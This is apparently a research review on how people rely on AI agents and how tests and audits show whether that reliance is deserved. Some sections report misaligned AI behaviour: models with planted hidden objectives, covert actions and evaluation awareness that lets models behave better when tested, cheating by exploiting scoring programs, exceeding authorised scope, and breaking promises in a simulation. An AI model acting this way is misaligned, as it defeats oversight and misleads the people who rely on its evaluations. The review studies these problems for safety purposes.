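If 1% of commands are dangerous, a user who catches all of them has an approval rate only one percentage point lower than an otherwise identical user who catches none. Refusing 3% of safe commands lowers the rate by about three points. The approval rate therefore mostly reflects how often people refuse harmless commands. A user who makes no mistakes would approve more commands than one who misses most of the dangerous ones but refuses 3% of the safe ones. An approval rate of 97% is consistent with both careful and careless review.

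The increase from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have proposed fewer commands they disliked. A researcher could estimate users' catch and false-alarm rates from the logs by using Anthropic's automatic check to sort commands by risk, though the check would sometimes sort them wrongly. The time between a prompt's appearance and the user's click would also help, because a user who clicks within half a second can't have read a long command.

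### Prompts that never appear

Approval rates also exclude every action the user wasn't prompted to approve. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is almost the same as allowing every command.

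These settings are stronger evidence of reliance than a single click, because one choice covers hundreds of later actions. However, they do not show whether the reliance is reckless. Bypassing the checks is far riskier on a machine that can reach a production database than on one that holds nothing valuable and has no access to the company's systems.

Standing rules also change what the approval rate measures. If a developer exempts routine commands, the remaining prompts are more likely to involve something unusual. A careful developer's approval rate could then fall even though they review as they did before.

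Anthropic compared permission modes among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, as mentioned in the opening section. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in which an automatic check reviewed the agent's actions. This comparison bears more directly on whether manual approval works, but users had chosen their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions get flagged. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, the share with serious harm would be lower for that mode.

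### Who makes the decisions

Developers may pay little attention to individual commands because they care more about what the agent is trying to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some support for this. It covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change.

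This fits the much higher rejection rate for plans than for commands. Many managers divide work with their staff similarly, which can be sensible if they check the results. But some execution decisions matter as much as the plan. For example, a developer may decide to delete old records and let the agent choose the command, and the wrong command could delete current records too.

The classifier also cannot detect who influenced a decision. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, analysts chose the methods themselves but usually picked the one their agent had argued for. A classifier might attribute such a decision to the user because the user stated it. The 70% is therefore better read as the share of planning decisions that users stated than as the share they reached independently.

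People with more expertise in a task delegated more of it. Claude took about 5 actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert. Sessions rated intermediate or higher succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. So heavier delegation does not necessarily mean less competent supervision. However, a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly may have made the user look more expert.

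### Code review at one company

A colleague who reviews the code can still catch many faults that a developer misses during a session. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

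The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. If 89% was the rate in early 2025, people did not review 11 of every 100 pull requests at that time. By April 2026, those 100 had become 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and did not review 99. The number that people reviewed had more than doubled, while the number they did not review had grown about ninefold.

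The remaining reviews also included written comments less often. The share of pull requests reviewed with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved twice as many. Like a click on a permission prompt, a silent approval is ambiguous, because the reviewer may have read the code closely and found nothing wrong.

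He and colleagues found little sign that these figures reflect developers coming to trust AI-written code more than their colleagues' code. When they compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-labelled requests also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. A shortage of reviewers explains the decline better. The number of developers who reviewed code grew only 1.5-fold, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

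The share of merged changes that developers later reverted did not rise, so the company saw no sudden collapse in quality. This is limited reassurance, because developers can revert a faulty change only once someone notices the fault, and fewer people were checking. The reversion rate also doesn't capture code that works today but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out such problems.

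### Agent-written code in public repositories

Anyone can count reviews in the public online code repositories where open-source developers work. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), a small non-academic survey, found that 44.3% of 230 merged pull requests by agents had no human reviewer other than the author. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by agents, both merged and unmerged, and found that 61% had no review from a person or a machine.

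Many projects review little of anyone's code, so neither figure shows that people review agents' code less strictly than other people's. In repositories where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, 29% of agent pull requests and 35% of human ones had no review. Their counts also imply that at least one person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. However, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on humans' pull requests.

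*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared about 2,000 pull requests in five repositories and found that people were stricter with agents' pull requests than with humans'. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the humans'. Of those without such approval, the projects merged 12% of the agents' and 61% of the humans', usually because the human authors merged their own work. These figures imply that about 19% of the merged agent pull requests had no independent approval, compared with 36% of the merged human ones. Almost all the agent pull requests came from one product, Devin, so results for other agents may differ.

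Low review rates can also reflect habits that developers had before they used agents, rather than trust in the agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the median gap between these and pull requests with detectable AI use was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people produced it. For contributors classed as running fleets of agents, the review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any use of agents, and it later fell below 30%.

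A recorded human review may also involve less human judgement than it appears to. In a survey described in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology start-up, examines agents that work through human accounts, which makes it harder to tell from the record who did what. It also notes that an approval applies to one version of the code. The code-sharing site GitHub can cancel an approval when the code changes, but only if the project has turned on that protection.

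### Delegation to a browser agent

Most of these records come from software development, where people can run tests and undo changes. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied a more general product, the web browser Comet, whose built-in agent can click, type and fill in forms. According to The Indian Express, the data covered hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions between July and October 2025. The researchers counted a request as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application.

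People mostly handed over mundane tasks, such as editing documents, searching for products and managing account settings. Personal use made up 55% of agentic requests, professional use 30% and education 16%. Unlike the participants in delegation experiments, these people chose the tasks themselves and faced the consequences of the results. But the log contains only the tasks they handed over. Someone who let Comet compare running shoes may have refused to give it access to their bank account, and the log would not show that refusal. The users were also early adopters of a new product.

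Comet's records can show even less about supervision than Claude Code's. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the features and safety of deployed agents, reports that Comet runs on its own once a user starts it, so users have no approvals to give or withhold. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, requests approval before sensitive operations. The survey also found no third-party safety testing of Comet, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether people delegated the right tasks to it.

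### Who holds the data

The companies that sell agents hold the most detailed records of how people supervise those agents, and they earn more when people rely on agents more. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

This interest may affect which figures the vendors publish and how they explain them, but it does not make their counts false, and Anthropic and OpenAI both published caveats that weaken their own findings. In February, Anthropic took the rise in auto-approval as a sign that experienced users were monitoring the agent actively, and advised policymakers against requiring people to approve every action. In August, it took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users were approving actions by reflex. Both conclusions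 favour letting the agent do more without asking, though both can be true, since people may ignore prompts but watch the agent in other ways.

Outside researchers can rarely check such conclusions. Privacy rules prevent even Anthropic's researchers from reading the conversations, so they depend on Claude to classify how people use Claude. OpenAI's study had two university authors whom the company paid as contractors, and Johnston and colleagues thank several people for reviewing the paper before publication. The study by He and colleagues was more independent because they got their data from a customer, but they cannot share the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

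Public data fill only some of the gaps. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) avoids vendors' logs by studying 177,000 tools that developers have built for agents. This helps show what agents are equipped to do, but not whether anyone supervises them. Johnston and colleagues mention SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions in which users often corrected the agent. Those sessions come from open-source developers, who may work differently from people with private code.

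In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on several plans, but at first left it optional for large corporate customers. If independent researchers had access to the logs, they could run a better study by comparing how interruptions, reviews and reversions changed in the two groups after that date. Changes among the corporate customers would reflect what was happening without the new default, which could help separate its effect from the effects of growing trust and better models.

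## Tests of whether the system deserves reliance

Usage records show how much developers let an agent work unsupervised, but they seldom show whether the agent deserved that reliance. Researchers can study this more directly by giving the agent tasks and recording what it does.

To test whether a system deserves reliance, some researchers have borrowed the investment game and had language models play it as trustor or trustee. Others test models on tasks closer to the work the models do, or check whether auditors can find a fault planted in a model.

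### Language models as trustors

Johnson and Obradovich (2022), in *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, tried to give a model something to lose. They told OpenAI's text-davinci-003 that Johnson would buy a fixed number of tokens, the units in which OpenAI charged for its models, if it wrote "B". If it wrote "A", he would buy between zero and three times that number, so choosing A meant depending on his generosity.

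The model chose A in 103 of 110 games when Johnson really would buy the tokens, and in 26 of 110 when the purchases were hypothetical. In a second experiment, with more uniform wording and automated play, the figures were 77 and 45. When the number of tokens was set at random instead of by Johnson, the model almost always took the fixed amount.

Johnson and Obradovich interpret this as behaviour consistent with trust. But the money for the tokens went to OpenAI, and the incentive reached the model only as a sentence in its prompt. The gap between real and hypothetical purchases also fell from 70 percentage points in the first experiment to 29 in the second, which suggests that details of the procedure had a large effect.

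In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether models could stand in for people in social science experiments. They gave GPT-4 and several weaker models 53 invented personas, each with a name, age, job and background, and had them play as trustors. GPT-4 sent $6.9 on average in the trust game and $6.3 in the dictator game.

Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's trust behaviour closely matches that of humans, partly because both sent more when the partner could return money. But if the amount sent is the sum of generosity and trust, expecting a return explains only 9% of what GPT-4 sent, compared with 39% for the people in Cox's experiment. A model can therefore send about as much as people do for mostly different reasons, or because of the persona in its prompt.

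### What models expect a trustee to return

People who use an AI system are usually in the trustor's position, so they need to know how the model behaves as a trustee. The investment game measures this by the share of money the model returns.

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, developed a method for measuring what a model assumes about this share before it has seen much evidence. They call this assumption the model's trustworthiness prior. The method works as follows:

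1. The researchers choose a starting share between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. A program simulates five exchanges in which the trustor sends $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. The trustee receives three times as much and returns each dollar with a probability equal to the current share.
3. The model sees the five results and predicts what fraction of 100 tokens a trustee would return in a new exchange.
4. The prediction becomes the new share, and the program simulates five new exchanges from it. The model doesn't see the old ones.
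5. The researchers repeat this for 30 rounds, with 30 separate runs from each of nine starting values.

The starting value gradually loses its influence because each prediction mixes the latest evidence with the model's prior. In a hypothetical example, a model's prior might be worth as much as having seen trustees receive $25 and return $10, a share of 0.4. The five exchanges always give the trustee $75 in total. If the trustee returns y of it, the model's best estimate is

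(10 + y) / (25 + 75).

With a starting share of 0.8, the trustee returns $60 on average, and the estimate falls to 0.70. It falls to about 0.63 in the next round and about 0.57 in the one after. Its distance from 0.4 shrinks by a quarter each round, so the starting value has almost no effect after 30 rounds.

This process recovers the average of the prior, but it recovers the spread only if each answer is a random draw from the model's beliefs. If the model always gives its best estimate, the results will cluster more tightly than its beliefs do.

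Yan and colleagues tested 20 models and compared them with Johnson and Mislin's data on people. The people returned 37.2% on average, or about $1.12 for each dollar sent. GPT-4.1's prior was closest to the human distribution. The priors of GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast were lower, and some models' priors had two separate peaks.

Yan and colleagues asked models to predict what "player B" would return, not what the models themselves would return. A model could predict that people would keep the money and still return half of it when playing. To check for this difference, they had GPT-4.1 play as trustee after seeing one earlier exchange. Predictions based on its elicited prior had a typical error of 0.119 in the share returned, compared with 0.127 for predictions based on data from people who had not interacted with the model and 0.161 for those that assumed all shares were equally likely. The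 elicited prior predicted GPT-4.1's behaviour best, but only slightly better than the human data.

GPT-4.1's expected share also depended on how the trustor was described. In the researchers' regression, describing the trustor as warm raised the share by 16 percentage points, while describing them as competent but not warm raised it by less than two. A single figure for the model's trustworthiness would therefore hide differences between partners.

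### Training on descriptions of AI users

A model's expectations about people come partly from its training text, which increasingly includes accounts of how people use AI. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested in *Social Priors* whether such accounts change how a model treats people. They wrote matched sets of synthetic articles, reports and forum threads based on the same 1,625 scenarios. In one set, most users of AI assistants wanted to help others, and in another, most wanted to exploit others. They trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on each set.

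When the researchers gave no record of the other player's past behaviour, the copy trained on helpful users (the "prosocial" model) predicted higher returns and sent more to unfamiliar people than the copy trained on exploitative users (the "antisocial" model). The researchers then provided such records, which showed how specific the difference was.

| Other player, after ten past exchanges | Prosocial model sent | Antisocial model sent |
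|---|---|---|
| Person who had returned generously | About $8.6 | $7.3 |
| AI-assistant user who had returned generously | About $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Person who had returned little | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| Random device with the same poor record | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The random device is a matched lottery. The antisocial model responded to whether a person controlled the return and was not just cautious with money, since it sent plenty to a device with a poor record.

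Sending less to exploitative people was not necessarily a worse decision, because the prosocial model would probably lose money by sending $4.3 to someone who had returned little in ten exchanges. But the antisocial model also sent a generous AI user less than half as much as the prosocial model did, although the two models predicted similar returns from that user ($15.2 and $14.9).

Some of these results depend on the model. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiments on OLMo-3.1-32B, whose antisocial version also sent less to unfamiliar people. However, both versions of OLMo sent more to the device than to a person with the same poor record, and the prosocial version sent the device more than the antisocial version did. The general effect on trust therefore looks more robust than the special distrust of people.

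### Stated beliefs and play

Asking a model how it would behave is easier than observing its behaviour, but its answers can be wrong. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, asked three open models how traits such as age or political views affect people's trust. They then had each model play the trust game as 50 invented people with different traits, and compared the model's predicted ranking of the groups with their ranking by the amounts sent. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were the same, and −1 would mean one was the reverse of the other.

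Across models and ways of asking, the median correlation ranged from 0 to 0.83. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B about interpersonal trust, it ranked age groups in exactly the opposite order to its play, but when they asked how many dollars each group would send, it ranked them correctly. In games of several rounds, the models' forecasts mostly became less accurate the further ahead they went.

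The models were playing characters, so these results concern a model's knowledge of its own simulations and may not apply to its ordinary behaviour. The results also predate most reasoning models, which Mannekote and colleagues suggest may be more consistent.

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, compared three measures of how much one model trusted another: a questionnaire, investment games and how easily the other model could persuade it to change its answers. They tried to build trust with methods such as a friendly conversation beforehand or a system prompt describing a long collaboration. This made models easier to persuade with the same message. But the methods that most increased trust on one measure often had little effect on another measure or lowered it.

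A developer deciding whether an agent can safely work with other agents would probably care most about how easily they can persuade it, because a malicious agent might talk it into something harmful. Buyl and colleagues' results suggest that measuring the agent's stated trust or its investments is not a good substitute for testing persuasion directly.

### From a game to a job

If a model returns half the money in a trust game, the result shows only how it behaves under those instructions. Someone using the model as a coding agent wants to know whether it will leave other people's files alone and report failed tests honestly. The game would help predict this only if the same disposition governed the model's behaviour in both settings.

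One reason to doubt this is that a model's behaviour in a game does not carry over reliably even to another description of the same game, as Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) found in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games, changing the story but not the payoffs. For each game, they used some of the descriptions to fit a formula that predicted the model's choices from the payoffs, then applied it to a description they had left out. They compared its predictions with those of a formula fitted to the left-out description itself.

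Their measure of the difference runs from 0, when the two formulas do equally well by any standard, to 1. It averaged 0.052 for choices between lotteries and 0.525 for the trust game. The trust game figure means that results from one wording can be a poor guide to results from another. It does not mean that half the predictions were wrong, because the measure describes the worst case. The averages come from four fairly small or old models. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, did well on three other games, but the researchers did not test it on the trust game.

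Consistency would not be enough either, because a model that always keeps the money is also consistent. Dong and colleagues argue that a model that serves the user well must be consistent when a situation has one best response for the user, giving that response however someone describes the situation.

Researchers question how well economic games represent ordinary life, even when the players are people. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) notes, for example, that people become less generous in a dictator game once they can also take money from the other player. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) calls for tests of whether models' behaviour in games carries over to conversations with real economic stakes.

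Such a test could measure the share that several dozen models return in the game under many wordings. Each model would then do ordinary work in which breaking the user's instructions would make the result look better, such as a coding task that it could appear to complete by deleting a failing test. If models that returned more also broke fewer instructions, and general ability did not explain the link, the game would have some predictive value. With 20 models, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Several models from the same company would provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

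In the closest existing result, Yan and colleagues compared their models' priors with scores on three benchmarks. On one of them, a safety benchmark, models with more human-like priors tended to give riskier answers (r = −0.58, p = 0.039). The correlation is negative because the researchers measured distance from the human distribution. One result at this significance level out of three comparisons is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to assume that a model with human-like priors is safer.

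Kumar and colleagues found some evidence that behaviour in games and elsewhere can have a common cause. They tested their models in a simulated fishery, where five agents share a lake and must limit their catches for the fish to recover. Groups of five copies of the original model, given some extra training in using tools, kept the fishery going for the full 12 months in all five runs. When the antisocial model replaced one of the copies, the fishery collapsed in all 15 runs, compared with one of 15 when the prosocial model did. The antisocial model exceeded its own stated limit in 82% of the months after it had made a promise.

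The amount sent in the trust game would not have identified the dangerous model. When there was no record of the other player, the antisocial model sent more than the original model, so someone who chose the model that sent more would have picked the one that destroyed the fishery. The antisocial model also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, yet it helped more with malicious requests than the original model did.

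### Audits with a planted objective

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model may have a sound model or a poor method. In an auditing exercise, researchers test the method by planting a fault in the model first. One team trains the model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams, who do not know what it is, try to find it. The main result is how often the auditors find it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes an early test of whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to give answers that it believed reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, would score highly. The model had formed these beliefs from documents describing supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Three of four auditing teams found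 the objective, and the team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data.

Three successes out of four show that an audit can work, but they are consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The comparison between teams is suggestive at best, since only one team had restricted access and it may have differed from the others in other ways.

Automated auditors can make many more attempts than human teams. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that a single AI investigator identified the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when a supervising system combined the findings of many investigations. These figures are more precise than the human teams' results, but they concern only one model with one kind of fault.

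Later work has therefore tested several kinds of fault. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and secret political loyalties. Auditors found a behaviour more easily when the model had been trained on documents describing it than when it had been trained on examples of it. How often auditors find a fault therefore depends on how the researchers planted it, and faults that arise by accident in ordinary training may be harder or easier to find than planted ones.

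A full evaluation also needs sound models, to measure the auditors' false-alarm rate. Suppose auditors catch 75% of bad models and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones, and that 5% of the models they examine are bad. Among 1,000 models, they would clear about 13 of the 50 bad models and 855 of the 950 sound ones. The chance that a cleared model is bad would be about 1.4%, down from 5% before the audit. With a catch rate of 13%, that chance would be about 4.8%, so the user would learn almost nothing from the audit clearing a model.

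### What a clean record shows

In most tests, the tester runs the system many times and counts failures rather than looking for a planted fault. A record with no failures is more reassuring the more trials it covers.

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Solving for p gives

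p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%.

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 99.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses would probably not appear in 300 trials, but it would occur about 100 times in a million uses. That may not matter if the fault only produces an ugly sentence, but 300 fault-free trials are far too few if it deletes a customer's data.

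The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. A tester who runs 30 scenarios ten times each has 300 results, but the ten results from one scenario may be nearly identical. If they always agreed, the tester would have only 30 independent trials, and the bound would be 10%.

The grader can miss failures too. If it catches 60% of them, 300 trials with no detected failures provide about as much evidence as 180 with a perfect grader, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.7%. Testers can estimate this catch rate by planting known failures among the transcripts, as Apollo Research did when it inserted synthetic attacks to test Anthropic's automatic check.

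Finally, the bound applies only to situations like those in the test. A coding agent that never deletes the wrong file in 30,000 small, tidy projects may still delete one in a large, disorganised project. More trials on small, tidy projects would tighten the bound but would not make it apply to large, disorganised ones.

### Evaluation awareness

Even a test that closely resembles real work can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for this recognition. A model can reveal it openly, for example by writing in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, or can act on it without mentioning it.

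In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information from the user. In o3, the rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%.

The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in an evaluation. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. o3's rate of covert actions in ordinary use could have been higher than the 0.4% measured in those tests.

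If a is the share of test runs that the model recognises, then

failure rate in the test = a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not).

Suppose a model recognises 80% of test runs as tests and never fails in those, but fails in 1% of the rest. It fails in 0.2% of test runs overall, and has a 55% chance of getting through 300 test runs without a failure. If it never mistakes ordinary use for a test, it will fail in 1% of uses, five times as often as in the test.

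The 3/n rule still gives a correct bound for the test, but only the 60 runs that the model did not recognise as tests are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the bound for those is 3/60, or 5%. In practice, testers don't know which 60 runs those are, because a model's reasoning may not mention everything that influences its answer. Counting the runs in which it mentions being tested gives, at best, a minimum for the number it recognised.

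Evaluation awareness has since limited what outside testers are willing to conclude. According to the system card, or safety test report, that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Apollo Research found no significant evidence of serious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model said so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment.

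A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines some tests more than others. The problem is greatest for tests of conduct, where the model is able to behave well in every case and the tester wants to know whether it will. A test of whether a model can solve a mathematical problem is less vulnerable, provided the model is trying, because recognising the test does not give it the answer.

### Scoring and release decisions in 2026

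A result can also depend on what the tester counts as success. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate depended on how METR scored cheating, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks that each take people eight hours, but 15 of those passes exploit a weakness in the scoring program. Counting the 15 as successes gives a success rate of 60%. Counting them as failures gives 45%, and leaving them out gives 45 of 85, or 53%. If the model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, it is above eight hours by the first and third methods and below eight hours by the second.

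Someone deciding whether to rely on the model should count cheating as failure, because the work they need has not been done. They should also look at cheating separately from open failure, because a user may build on an unfinished task that the model has made look complete.

A test of conduct can affect whether people get to rely on a system at all. In September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the model had broken a contract that matters for almost any agent, however good its work was otherwise.

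Failing such a test is usually stronger evidence than passing it. If models behave better when they detect a test, the failure rate in use is likely to be at least as high as in the test. But the rate in use could also be lower, since a model might exceed its authority in a test because it detects that nothing there is real.

To show that a revised model no longer had the fault, OpenAI would need to test it in new scenarios, because a model can learn to pass the old ones without changing its behaviour elsewhere. To be 95% confident that the model exceeded its scope in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, OpenAI would need about 3,000 independent trials with no failures, in conditions that the model could not tell apart from real work.

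## What carries over from trust experiments between people

A developer can run a model 3,000 times under controlled conditions, which nobody could do with a human trustee. AI systems also differ from the human partners for whom economists designed trust experiments. Those experiments assume that the partner has interests, can betray, has a reputation to lose, will be much the same tomorrow, and is about as good at one task as at similar ones. If one of these assumptions fails, the experiment still records what people did, but their behaviour may not mean what it would with a human partner.

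### A partner with interests

In the investment game, the trustee keeps whatever they don't return. This conflict of interest makes sending money an act of trust. If the trustee had no use for the money, the trustor would only be guessing what an indifferent partner would do.

A language model has no use for money, and when it "keeps" $12, the money stays in the researchers' budget unless they arrange for someone to receive it. *Social preferences toward humans and machines* reviewed the instructions of more than 160 experiments on how people cooperate with machines, and found that they differed drastically in what happened to the machine's earnings and in what participants knew about them. Sending the machine nothing might therefore deprive a stranger of money in one experiment but not in another, so the amounts sent are not comparable.

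People's beliefs about a partner's interests can change their behaviour even if the payoffs stay the same. Butler and Miller (2014), in *Social Risk*, had students choose between a guaranteed €10 and a gamble that paid €15 or €8, depending on another person's choice. That person got €22 when the student got €8. In one version, the other person chose between two options without knowing that the choice affected anyone's earnings. Students who knew this demanded about the same odds of getting €15 as when a random device decided the outcome. They demanded better odds when the other person knew the stakes.

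People often don't think an AI system is indifferent to the result. If they did, they might similarly treat it as a lottery. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes experiments in which players expected an AI to be more self-serving and less fair than a person. They offered it less money and refused to cooperate, although it usually chose whatever gave the two players the most in total. Researchers who don't mention the AI's interests therefore leave participants to make their own assumptions about them.

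Conflicts of interest still arise outside the laboratory, even though money has no value to the model. A company that sells a shopping assistant may earn commission on what the assistant recommends, and could train it to favour expensive products. To reproduce this, an experiment should pay the AI's winnings to someone who plays the company's role, and tell participants who receives the money.

### Betrayal and bad luck

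Losing money to a dishonest partner can feel worse than losing the same amount in a lottery. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) measured this difference with three versions of the experiment described in the section on trust games. People could have $10 for certain or take a risk that paid $15 or $8, and they named the lowest chance of getting $15 at which they would take the risk.

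| Version | What decided the outcome | Who else received money | People deciding | Average chance of $15 demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | A partner's choice | The partner, who got $15 by being trustworthy and $22 otherwise | 31 | 54% |
| Risky dictator game | A lottery | A passive recipient, who got the same sums | 29 | 32% |
| Decision problem | A lottery | Nobody | 25 | 37% |

In the trust game, 9 of the 31 partners (29%) chose to be trustworthy. Bohnet and Zeckhauser then put 29 white marbles in an urn of 100 to give both lotteries the same odds. Participants named their figures without knowing the true chance.

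In the risky dictator game, which serves as a control, another person's earnings depend on the outcome but that person makes no decision. People did not demand better odds there than when they were the only ones being paid, so concern about the other person's earnings doesn't explain the 54% in the trust game.

We can express this difference in dollars. Suppose a person values money in proportion to the amount, and being betrayed feels as bad as losing a further b dollars. They will be indifferent between the safe and risky options when

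15p + (8 − b)(1 − p) = 10,

which gives

p = (2 + b) / (7 + b).

If b is zero, the person demands a chance of 29%. For someone who demands 54%, b is about $3.90, and for someone who demands 32%, it is about $0.35. On these assumptions, betrayal felt about as bad as losing another $3.50. Bohnet and Zeckhauser point out that people may also enjoy having their trust rewarded, in which case betrayal would have to feel worse than this to produce the same figures.

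*Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) found the same general pattern in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. *What you don't know won't hurt you* used a different design to separate dislike of betrayal from a general dislike of losses, and also found that the prospect of betrayal made people less willing to trust. Fetchenhauer and Dunning got the opposite result, described earlier, when people chose directly between a safe and a risky option.

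In another version of Butler and Miller's experiment, the partner knew the stakes and could want the €22, but the researchers had relabelled the options so that the partner couldn't tell which one paid it. Students then accepted worse odds than they did from a random device. This suggests that people demand better odds from a partner than from a random device only if the partner has opposing interests and can act on them. An AI system that plays well but whose winnings go to nobody has no such interests, so people who understand this should not demand better odds from it.

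Experiments with machines partly support this prediction. *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, 2025) compared human trustees with a machine that reproduced human choices with the same probabilities. Participants trusted the humans less, even after the researchers controlled for participants' beliefs about how others would behave and their attitudes to unknown odds. Facial-expression software also recorded more anger towards the human trustees while participants were deciding.

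Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2019), in *Trust in humans and robots*, also based their robots' decisions on earlier human ones, but found that people invested similar amounts in humans and robots, although their social emotions differed between the two.

Kormylo (2023), in *A Jagged Little Pill*, tested betrayal by an adviser. In each of 40 rounds of a financial trading game, 275 people could make their own investment decision or use an expert's advice. Some had a human expert and others an algorithm, but the same algorithm produced the advice for both groups. Some participants learned of a slight chance that the expert would make a self-interested decision on their behalf, others learned of a slight chance of an accidental error, and a control group received neither warning.

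The warning about self-interest reduced use of the human expert by about 16% (p = 0.024), while the warning about errors had almost no effect. A general fear of bad advice cannot explain either result. The warning about self-interest did not significantly change use of the algorithm.

A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not prove that the groups differ. Kormylo's second experiment, with students, provides a better test. The warning reduced use of the human expert by 12%, though this was not quite significant (p = 0.09). Its effect on use of the algorithm was significantly weaker (p = 0.026).

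*Till Tech Do Us Part*, the journal version by Kormylo and three co-authors, reports that avoiding the human expert also reduced earnings by 20%. The evidence was weak in the first experiment ($2.15, p = 0.072) but stronger in the second ($2.13, p = 0.003).

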